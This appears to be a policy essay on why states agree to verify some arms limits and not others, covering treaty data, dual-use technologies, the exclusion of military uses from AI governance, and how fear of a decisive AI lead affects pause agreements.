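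Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track it. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would not accept limits without inspections.

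The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when checking it would have required inspectors, but they agreed on SALT I once satellites could count launchers. In the first round of INF talks, the Americans demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". They later realised that this would give Soviet inspectors the same access to American radar and stealth technology, and both sides settled for more limited inspections.

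The interwar comparison is the most convincing because the same governments agreed to limit ships but not aircraft in the same period. In the Cold War cases, other things also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union far behind the United States in long-range missiles, but by 1972 it had more. Satellites improved as the balance became more equal, so we cannot tell which change made SALT I possible. Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks, and his government decided that inspections would embarrass the Soviet military more than endanger the country. Leaders can therefore judge the danger of the same inspections differently.

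The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes them important, but it does not mean that fear of inspection caused that much spending.

### The claim that arms control requires parity

Strategic parity, or rough equality of overall military power, is the main rival explanation for the timing of SALT I. On 24 September 2026, McGuire used it to argue that the United States should widen its lead in AI before seeking a deal with China. He wrote that every past bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either at parity or after one side had concluded that it could not win. Mahmood (2026) published nearly the same sentences in November in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, but McGuire appears to be their original author.

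Others had made narrower versions of the argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) considered a deal limiting only American and Chinese nuclear weapons effectively impossible, because China could accept parity but the United States could not. A War on the Rocks article argues only that some strategic agreements rest partly on accepting parity.

Among the Cold War agreements, the Limited Test Ban Treaty is the hardest to reconcile with McGuire's claim. The United States was well ahead in 1963, and the Soviet Union had not given up, since it went on to build more missile launchers than the Americans had. McGuire counts the treaty as equal because both sides accepted the same limits after testing extensively, but equality in testing is much less than overall parity. He could correctly reply that the treaty barely held back Soviet weapons, but that suggests a weaker rule, that unequal rivals can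 agree on limits that leave the weaker one free to catch up.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did limit the weaker side's main weapons. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. McGuire's claim covers only bilateral agreements, so this five-member treaty does not strictly contradict it. Still, Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States even though the two were rivals measuring their navies against each other.

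Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed that his country could not afford to outbuild the United States, which fits the idea of a side that knows it cannot win. But Japan also gained security near home, because the United States promised not to fortify most Pacific islands. Britain gave up its long-standing naval lead and accepted equality with the United States, although American shipyards might soon have ended that lead anyway.

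The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is deliberately unequal: five countries may keep nuclear weapons, while all other members renounce them in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Many members could not have built a bomb, but West Germany and Sweden probably could have, and neither had lost an arms race. The treaty is therefore strong evidence against the idea that security agreements in general need equality. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because many of the countries that could have built a bomb were American allies under American protection. China, a rival of both superpowers, joined only in 1992, as one of the five countries allowed nuclear weapons.

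The INF Treaty's unequal reductions support McGuire's claim in one respect. He argues that Gorbachev had decided by 1987 that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the competition. Yet the Soviet and American long-range arsenals were still roughly equal, so the treaty would also fit the claim if Gorbachev had been confident. A claim that fits the treaty either way is very hard to refute. To test it fairly, we would need evidence from before each signing that a government thought it had lost, as we have for Katō.

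There are also few cases for testing whether parity is necessary. McGuire's list consists of treaties between one pair of countries, which negotiated most of them after reaching parity around 1970, when they could hardly have signed many agreements as unequals. The record supports the view that rivals want terms that do not weaken them militarily and that such terms are easier to find at parity, but it does not show that parity is necessary.

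### After New START

The test ban remains in force and the hotline still exists, but the limits on American and Russian weapons have ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because of what New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* calls "third-party pressures". It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. China belonged to neither treaty and had built many missiles of the kind the INF Treaty banned.

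START I expired in 2009, and the United States and Russia signed New START the next year. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to Drozdenko (2026) in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. It also limited each to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded an end to American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States stopped in response, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

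In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but never followed up (The Moscow Times, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026), and his administration wanted China to join the talks. Russia says it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does. In the same year, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without agreeing on a final document (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

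China's growing arsenal makes equality harder to define. The latest figures in *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) are about 3,700 warheads for the United States, 4,600 for Russia and more than 600 for China, which is on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, expect China to have 1,500 by 2035. The two larger powers will not cut to China's level, and Lewis thinks verifying such cuts would require inspections beyond any China has accepted.

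On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits. Lewis suggests each country pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, a number all three are already below. The United States had 659 and Russia 540 when they last exchanged figures in 2022, and Lewis estimates that China has about 490, or about 640 if it fills its empty silos. The countries can count missiles and bombers by satellite well enough for a political pledge, so none would have to admit inspectors. As in SALT I, warheads would remain unlimited, and China could keep catching up.

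## What treaty data show about security and environmental agreements

The best-known arms treaties come from one pair of rivals, and the ozone regime is well known because it succeeded. Famous treaties may therefore be too unusual to test the claim well. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has tried to avoid this problem by drawing treaties at random and comparing their provisions. Her data support part of Lipson's argument about monitoring, but they can't show how often states fail to cooperate, because they include only agreements that states reached.

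### How Koremenos sampled and coded treaties

Koremenos's Continent of International Law project uses agreements that governments have registered with the United Nations. Governments have good reason to register agreements, because they cannot invoke an unregistered one before any UN body. Koremenos listed the agreements under the UN's subject headings, put them in random order, and then left out those that did not qualify, such as deals between one state and an international organisation (*The Continent of International Law*, working paper, 2009). The project does not include informal agreements.

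The full sample in Koremenos's *What's Left Out and Why?* (2012) has 234 agreements, of which 103 concern economics, 47 security, 43 the environment and 41 human rights. Koremenos sampled each field separately, so these numbers do not show which field has more treaties.

The economics field is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers money, investment, finance and farm commodities, but not general trade agreements like those Grieco studied. The security field is broader than its name suggests. Many of its agreements implement the American Mutual Security Act of 1951, according to Koremenos (2019) in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*. That law provided aid to friendly countries, so much of the security sample consists of American aid to friends rather than arms limits between rivals.

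At least two trained coders read each agreement and answered more than 500 questions about its text, such as whether it has a withdrawal clause. A separate group used the treaty's goals and historical background to judge what problems the states faced. Keeping the groups apart was sensible, because a coder who had just read a long inspection clause might assume that cheating was hard to detect.

Two of these problems matter most here. States have an "enforcement problem" if they are tempted to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and "uncertainty about behaviour" if they cannot easily observe what others do. A 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Øresund, the strait between them, has both. Towns and factories save money by treating less of their wastewater, and nobody can reliably see it with the naked eye.

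### Monitoring

If Lipson is right, states should want more monitoring in security treaties, because a hidden breach can do them more damage. This holds for arms control. Koremenos (2016) found in *Monitoring provisions* that 89% of disarmament agreements call for monitoring, compared with 60% of the whole sample.

Monitoring also varies widely among security agreements. According to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), 63% of disarmament agreements involve an international organisation in monitoring, but less than a quarter of other security agreements do. This suggests that monitoring depends on how much harm a breach could do rather than on whether an agreement is classed as a security agreement. For example, a friendly country's misuse of American aid would frustrate the United States but not endanger it.

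Koremenos argues that states add monitoring mainly when they are uncertain about each other's behaviour. But in an earlier version of the sample, with 145 agreements, her coders found this uncertainty in seven of 25 environmental agreements (28%) and only two of 25 security agreements (8%). Lipson would have expected the reverse. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance. It could also be due to the aid agreements, or to rivals signing only what they can easily check.

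The coders found an enforcement problem in similar shares of security agreements (24%) and environmental ones (20%), which fits Fearon's view that different issues share the same basic structure. However, the coding records whether states are tempted to cheat, not how much a cheated state would lose. It classifies both a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius and a convention restricting certain conventional weapons as prisoner's dilemmas. The data therefore cannot test Lipson's argument about the exploitation loss, the more important half of his explanation.

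The share of treaties with monitoring clauses also does not show how much the monitoring reveals. Raustiala's *Information and International Agreements* (2010) points out that some institutions have intrusive monitoring systems, while others use self-reporting, which is often unreliable. For example, governments' own reports did not reveal the illegal CFC-11 production. Rivals may choose weak monitoring because strong inspections would expose too much.

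The data provide only weak evidence about relative gains. In the earlier sample, 32% of the security agreements gave members unequal rights, for instance in voting or monitoring, compared with 8% of the environmental ones, even though rivals who fear each other's gains should insist on equal terms. The aid agreements may explain this, since donors often want to check how a recipient uses their help.

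### Leaving a treaty

Lipson's argument also implies that states should want to be able to leave security treaties quickly, because a state that discovers cheating may need to rearm at once. In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (2018), the political scientist Sarah Kreps describes a related dilemma in nuclear agreements, where fear of cheating makes states want more binding rules even though those rules would constrain them too. An exit clause makes that constraint easier to accept.

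In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), Koremenos reports that 70% of the agreements in the sample have withdrawal clauses and 19% have escape clauses, which let a state set aside some obligations in special circumstances. Only 13 agreements have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. These figures combine all four fields, so they cannot be used to test the prediction about security. Researchers can test it using the data and coding rules on the project's public *Data Files* page.

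The texts of four well-known treaties give the prediction some support, because states can leave the two nuclear agreements faster than the two environmental ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and SALT I required six. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country must wait four years after taking on its obligations, then give a year's notice. The Paris Agreement requires three years' membership and a year's notice. But the nuclear agreements require a departing state to explain which extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests, while the environmental ones require no reason.

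Even the prediction is less certain than it looks. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that withdrawal clauses can encourage states to join in two ways. They reassure a state that it can leave if the others do, and a long notice period protects it against a partner that leaves suddenly to gain an advantage. A state that fears being cheated wants a short notice period for itself and a long one for its rival, but a treaty normally gives both the same one.

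States can also limit how long a treaty lasts. Just over half of environmental agreements have an end date, compared with more than 80% of economic ones. Koremenos attributes end dates mainly to uncertainty about how the benefits will turn out. In the earlier sample, her coders found this uncertainty in 80% of economic agreements, 68% of security agreements and 48% of environmental agreements. If she is right, security agreements should have end dates more often than environmental ones even if no state fears cheating, so finding this pattern would not by itself support Lipson's argument.

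The expected difference between security and environmental agreements is less clear for dispute settlement. About half of all agreements provide for it, but fewer than a third of environmental agreements do. A tribunal can help when states disagree about what a treaty means, but it is of little use to a state that has just lost a war.

### Punishment with the type of problem held constant

Punishment clauses allow a better comparison because Koremenos gives figures for every field and tests whether the differences have other causes. Her probit regression estimates how each feature of an agreement changes the probability that it includes punishment, holding the other features constant. The first row of the table gives the share of agreements in her sample that include punishment. The other rows show what her estimates imply for agreements with an enforcement problem but no uncertainty about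 behaviour and no domestic difficulty in keeping promises.

| | Economics | Environment | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreements in the sample | 46% | 9% | 17% |
| Enforcement problem, more than two members | 80% | 13% | 46% |
| Enforcement problem, two members | 44% | 2% | 14% |

The raw difference between security and the environment is eight agreements against four, which could easily be chance. The difference becomes larger and statistically significant once Koremenos controls for the listed problems states face and for whether the agreement is bilateral. So the fields differ even when states face the same listed problems. This does not show that the "security" label itself matters, because the coding leaves out how large the loss is and how long detection takes.

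Koremenos explains the high share in economics by arguing that states can credibly threaten a punishment only if they will still want to carry it out after a breach. If a coffee exporter sells more than its quota, the other exporters may be glad to cut its next quota. But punishing a country that has secretly rearmed is expensive and may start a war.

She defines punishment broadly. She counts the bans on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons on the seabed as agreements that provide for it, because members can complain to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action, so complaints pose little threat to them or their close allies.

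The coding can also miss punishments that a treaty's text leaves out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment clause, although members could be very tempted to cheat. Koremenos thinks that states sometimes omit such clauses on purpose, understanding that punishment may follow anyway. The Montreal Protocol is also coded as having no punishment clause. Its 1987 text left members to decide later how to treat violations, and they eventually gave themselves the power to suspend a violator's treaty rights. The figure for environmental agreements is therefore low partly because members put some punishment rules outside the original treaty text.

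### Agreements that nobody signed

These figures cover only agreements that states concluded. Koremenos recognises that decades of failed cooperation between the United States and Cuba matter for data like hers, but a failed negotiation produces no treaty to code.

Suppose governments could make 100 security deals and 100 environmental deals. The last column of the table matches the shares of agreements in which Koremenos's coders found uncertainty about behaviour. The other numbers are invented.

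| | Possible deals | Possible deals that are hard to check | Signed deals | Signed deals that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 100 | 75 (75%) | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Environment | 100 | 35 (35%) | 75 | 21 (28%) |

Here governments sign only 2 of the 75 security deals that are hard to check, because a hidden breach could be disastrous. They sign 21 of the 35 environmental deals that are hard to check, because they can survive being cheated. Possible security deals are more than twice as likely as environmental ones to be hard to check, but someone who looked only at signed treaties would think security deals were easier to check.

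Compliance figures would be just as misleading. If states kept 95% of the deals that are easy to check and 60% of those that are hard to check, they would keep 92% of signed security deals and 85% of signed environmental deals. If they signed every possible deal, they would keep 69% in security and 83% in the environment.

The last column could also look the same if security deals really are easier to check. Koremenos's regression does not solve this problem, because it compares only signed agreements. Among security deals with an enforcement problem, for example, states may have signed only those where the temptation to cheat was mild.

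One remedy is to study failed proposals. Kreps's dataset covers arms control agreements proposed since 1945 and records whether and when each was signed and came into force. Researchers can use it to compare successful proposals with failed ones, as Coe and Vaynman did with SALT I and the failed missile freeze of 1964.

Proposals are an imperfect record of which agreements were possible. Governments may never propose a deal they consider hopeless, and they sometimes propose one they expect the other side to reject. In 1959 Khrushchev called for complete disarmament within four years, which many Western officials dismissed as propaganda. Counting his proposal as a failed agreement would exaggerate how close the two sides came to cooperating.

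Selection also complicates newer research on which treaty designs work. In a 2025 thesis at Leiden University, Lippert scored European conventional arms agreements since the end of the First World War on how much authority they gave to outside bodies. The overall score was only weakly related to whether an agreement succeeded, but success was strongly related to the presence of other states or international organisations. Outsiders may have helped, for instance by making accusations of cheating more credible. But states may also be more willing to admit outsiders when they already intend to comply, and it is hard to separate these explanations using data on signed agreements.

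### Why counting treaties does not measure depth

Ronald Mitchell's International Environmental Agreements Database lists more than 1,300 agreements among several countries and more than 2,200 between two. These totals depend heavily on what counts as an agreement, so they don't by themselves show that states cooperate more on the environment than on security. For example, the database lists protocols and amendments separately, so the ozone regime appears several times.

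Koremenos's rules also count renegotiated agreements separately. The United States and Taiwan made four food aid agreements between 1957 and 1967, each adjusting the goods and quantities. Koremenos regards the four as one durable relationship, but a count of treaties would make that relationship look four times as cooperative as a single ten-year agreement.

Counting also gives every agreement the same weight. The INF Treaty, under which more than 2,600 missiles were destroyed, would add one to a total. So would an agreement in Koremenos's sample in which the United States and Britain promised to share their geographic and oceanographic research. Koremenos has a good reason for including small agreements, since a treaty between two poor countries may improve many lives while a nearly universal one changes very little. But that is a reason to measure what each treaty does, which a count cannot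 do.

A treaty's duration is also a poor guide to its depth. Koremenos contrasts the coffee agreements, which lasted only a few years at a time, with the permanent convention against racial discrimination. The coffee agreements required the United States to help enforce export quotas, against its usual free-market principles. She argues that they were probably the deeper commitment, because the convention required much less change in American practice.

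## Cooperating on civil uses of a technology while leaving out military ones

Governments that cannot agree to limit a technology's military uses may still agree about its civil ones. They can write rules for civil uses and leave armed forces out, or ban a weapon and inspect the civil industry that could make it. At Kyoto, for example, negotiators agreed that countries need not count emissions from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter. This exemption did little harm to the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide from a fighter jet has the same effect as a tonne from an airliner. Leaving out the military is riskier when the military uses are the dangerous ones, or when nobody can tell them from civil uses.

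### Recognising military use and inspecting it safely

Almost every technology has both civil and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states limit some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties matter. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civil use. This is easier when the military and civil versions look different, are developed differently, are found in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. A battleship has guns and armour that no freighter has, but a military drone can look like a civilian one. An agreement needs more monitoring when the two versions are more alike.

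The other property is integration, or how widely a technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. It affects how much inspectors learn about matters outside the agreement. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks, but one checking a drone factory for armed models may find weak points in other military drones, as well as commercial designs worth stealing. Coe and Vaynman had already argued that inspections can reveal too much, and integration helps predict when they will.

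Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. The table shows the number of cases in which states reached some agreement.

| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 of 2: long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology | 3 of 6: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
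| **Many uses** | 16 of 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | 1 of 5: modern biological technology, but not cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space technology since 1970 |

States reached agreements in all 18 cases where military use was easy to recognise, but in only four of the other 11. The cases are not independent, however, because the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe covers several of the technologies. Victors also imposed three of the 18 agreements on defeated countries.

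The history of space weapons is more persuasive than the counts. In the 1960s American intelligence agencies were confident that they could recognise a Soviet weapon in orbit, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons there without inspections. Spacecraft then became more versatile. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the two governments discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk". The same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, so hostility alone can't explain why they didn't agree on a ban.

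The theory offers another reason why the missile freeze failed in 1964 and SALT I succeeded in 1972. In 1962 the CIA reported that Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the two were easier to tell apart, and satellites had also become better at seeing launchers.

Vaynman and Volpe's 29 cases do not include AI. They left out technologies that only enhance other weapons or serve as components of them, which describes much of AI. In their conclusion, they expect AI to fall into what they call the dead zone, along with cyber weapons and drones. The evidence of what an AI system is for lies inside its software, and letting inspectors examine that software might reveal how many of a government's other systems work. They therefore think efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable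 challenges". This prediction is an extrapolation. They note that states had little to gain from limiting most of the excluded technologies, so the record offers little evidence about a technology of this kind that states badly want to limit.

### Nuclear material

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have renounced nuclear weapons may still enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, the two ways to make material for a bomb. In 1963 American intelligence described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". An American official explained in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear plant but seldom reveal what was going on in it.

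The treaty's solution is to keep track of the material:

1. Each member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and plants to the IAEA.
2. Inspectors compare the plant's records with their own measurements.
3. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

The agency decides how often to check partly by how quickly a state could use the material in a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium (8 kilograms) within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before it can be used in a bomb. In repeated-game terms, it tries to keep the detection lag shorter than the conversion time.

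States accepted this intrusion because nuclear technology has few uses. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage against their nuclear companies, but did not mention any danger to the rest of their armed forces. They also thought Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany had no secret bomb programme.

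The system failed in Iraq, which had joined the treaty and let inspectors count its declared material. But Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium in buildings it had not declared, some of them at the research centre the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors learned how far Iraq had got only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

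Encouraging civil use can also give a country the means to build a weapon. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that technology and trained people from the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India had never joined it.

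### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, with no exemption for armed forces. Under the treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is meant for, so the convention also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists. The strictest list covers sarin and others with almost no civil use. A country may hold no more than a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as research and testing protective equipment. The middle list includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The most lenient list includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used in huge quantities to make plastics. Factories that handle listed chemicals above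 certain amounts must declare them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects some of those sites.

Chemical companies lobbied during the negotiations over the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets, and the rules let a plant cover equipment that inspectors do not need to see. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in the other's territory, though no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

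Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had dropped chlorine from helicopters in 2014 and 2015 and had used sarin again in 2017. The convention's lists of controlled chemicals include sarin but omit chlorine, because waterworks and factories everywhere need it. Using chlorine as a weapon was still illegal, but inspectors could not have prevented it by counting cylinders, and investigators could start work only after people had been exposed to the gas.

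### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also separates uses by purpose. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It has no lists of agents and no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many do not submit them. Members can also complain to the UN Security Council. From 1995 they negotiated over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk, which are the two problems in Vaynman and Volpe's theory.

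The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation presented as a civilian maker of medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and although Western officials were suspicious, Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

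Governments may have signed the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections because they thought they could survive if others cheated. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, when many officials considered them unreliable, and it could threaten nuclear retaliation. If so, governments could tolerate slow detection, as they did with illegal CFC-11, but they were only guessing that the damage from cheating would be small.

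Vaynman and Volpe use integration to explain why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not. But they code modern biology and chemistry the same way, as having few military uses and many civil ones, and then put them in different rows of the table. If chemistry were moved to biology's row, there would be agreements in two of the five cases with few uses in the hard-to-recognise column, and in two of the six with many. Integration would then seem to make almost no difference. A simpler explanation is that an army needs tonnes of nerve gas, which must be made in a factory and stored in a depot, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a single vial.

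### AI rules that stop at the military line

The main international agreements on AI leave military use out, as their wording shows.

| Instrument | Exclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Covers systems "in the non-military domain" | Adopted by consensus, not binding |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, created in August 2025 | Non-military uses only | Advisory, with a second dialogue to come |
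| Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, 2024 | "Matters relating to national defence" | Binding on countries that ratify it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | In force, with duties that start in stages |

In Europe, the legal limits that keep military uses out of AI rules are older than the attempts to regulate AI. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 keeps national defence out of all its work, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Both organisations would have had to leave out military AI even if no government had minded including it, so its exclusion does not show that governments tried to regulate it and found it too sensitive.

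The EU's AI Act exempts AI used "exclusively" for military purposes, so it still covers the civil side of a dual-use model. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and to an army, it must follow the Act when it puts the model on the civil market, but the army's own use is exempt. The Act does not apply at all to a model that a defence ministry builds for its own military use.

Leaving out military uses has not made it easy to agree on civil ones. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft about the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, including the scientific panel and the dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the EU said it prejudged a separate UN process. Canada called its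 objections mainly procedural.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that the United States has no reason to restrain its AI companies through treaties when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine its companies' confidential models. Exempting armies from a treaty would remove neither obstacle, because the companies and models are mostly civilian.

### Talks on military AI

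Governments discuss military AI separately from civil AI, and many will vote for a resolution that requires little of them. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which the United States co-sponsored, passed by 159 votes to 2. It affirms that international law applies to military AI but sets no limits. The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that North Korea and Russia had voted against the resolution in committee.

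A year later the United States had changed sides. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that both countries opposed two new resolutions in committee. One, a follow-up on military AI, passed the full Assembly by 167 votes to 5. The other, which demanded human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the UN lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in 2024 that humans should decide whether to launch nuclear missiles, so the votes against do not mean that these states want machines to decide. They may object to other countries writing rules for their arsenals.

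These majorities are far larger than the one for the civil draft in November 2026, so whether a text covers military uses does not predict how many governments will vote for it, though it is a better guide to which ones will vote against it. The most heavily armed states can ignore a resolution they dislike, but in forums that decide by consensus they can block a decision.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, take place by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the negotiators agreed on a text defining the weapons. By one campaign group's count, 98 states favoured or were open to a binding treaty, and supporters of a ban hoped that a conference in November would start negotiations on one. Jurist's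 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that American and Russian opposition prevented this. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said that existing law was enough. Members instead gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument, and will decide later whether it should be binding.

Exempting military uses does not help with autonomous weapons, because everyone agrees that the weapons are military. An agreement to limit them would have to distinguish a drone whose operator approves each shot from an identical drone whose software can fire without approval, and an army could turn the first into the second with a software update.

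### One model for both sides of the line

Dodge and Hochberg object to dividing AI into civil and military uses because a lawyer, a fraudster and a biologist can all use one general-purpose model on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They add that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers in 2026. A company repairing its software and an intelligence service breaking into it would both want a list of those flaws. They conclude that the United States should reject AI arms control and instead deny its rivals chips and other inputs.

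They are right about the model, which could hardly do worse on Vaynman and Volpe's test. They are less convincing when they say that neither computing power nor models are "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Their own policy depends on governments tracking chips well enough to withhold them, and they admit that some chips get through. Refusing to sell a chip is easier than counting the chips a rival already has, but both require some idea of where chips go.

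How much the objection matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If governments want to stop employers from using biased software to choose staff, exempting armies doesn't harm job applicants, and the rule works even if an army uses the same model to plan air strikes. But if governments want to stop anyone from building a model that can break into power grids, a military exemption leaves out most of what the agreement was supposed to prevent. A government could move the project to its defence ministry without technically breaking the agreement, or it could train the model for civil customers and later use it for attacks.

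Nuclear inspectors avoid this difficulty by tracking an input. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are scarce and easy to weigh. The closest equivalent in AI is large collections of advanced chips, but counting chips shows how much computing a country can do, not what it is computing. Inspectors would also have to visit data centres that serve banks, hospitals and armies at once, whereas the IAEA visits plants that mostly just handle nuclear material.

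Vaynman and Volpe also suggest limiting what states do with a technology rather than what they possess. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did this by banning the use of poison gas and germs in war but not the weapons themselves. A similar rule for AI might ban attacks on hospitals' computers, whatever model the attacker used. Inspectors would not need to examine anyone's software, but other states could respond only after an attack, and they would first have to work out who was behind it. An attack on a computer may leave much less evidence than the bomb fragments and soil samples that the investigators in Syria had to examine.

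## Fear of a decisive advantage in AI agreements

Some people who follow AI closely fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. They think a state that falls far enough behind in AI would lose the ability to respond, which it would still have after a cyberattack on its hospitals.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual reasoning before criticising it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work, could do most jobs, including scientific research. The state that controlled it would pull ahead in wealth and technology and could turn both into military superiority. Many also expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems until they reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.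 A lead of a few months could then grow very quickly.

The belief that AI could give one state a decisive advantage makes a pacing agreement, which limits how fast anyone develops the most capable AI, look extremely risky. A state that kept the agreement while its rival broke it could lose its independence. It could then no longer retaliate, so the threat of retaliation would not deter cheating. This fear can block an agreement even if no such advantage is possible.

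### A pause with an eight-month lead

Suppose the leading state is 8 months ahead and both sides believe a 10-month lead would be decisive. They agree to pause, but each needs 3 months to discover that the other has secretly carried on. A month of cheating brings a month of progress. If the laggard cheats, the lead falls to 5 months before the leader notices, but the leader is still ahead. If the leader cheats, the lead reaches 11 months before the laggard notices, which is too late. The laggard therefore has to detect cheating within 2 months.

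The leader has far more time, because the laggard would have to cheat for 8 months to catch up and another 10 to gain a decisive lead of its own.

| Lead when the pause begins | Time the laggard has to detect cheating | Time the leader has to detect cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| 8 months | 2 months | 18 months |

Inspections that take 3 months to expose a breach would satisfy both sides in the first two rows, but only the leader in the third. This is a reason to expect agreement to be easier near parity, regardless of what the Cold War treaties show.

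The laggard's real deadline would probably be earlier. If its researchers needed a month to restart, it would have only one month to detect cheating. It would also have only one month if the leader's AI did so much of the research that a month of cheating brought two months of progress.

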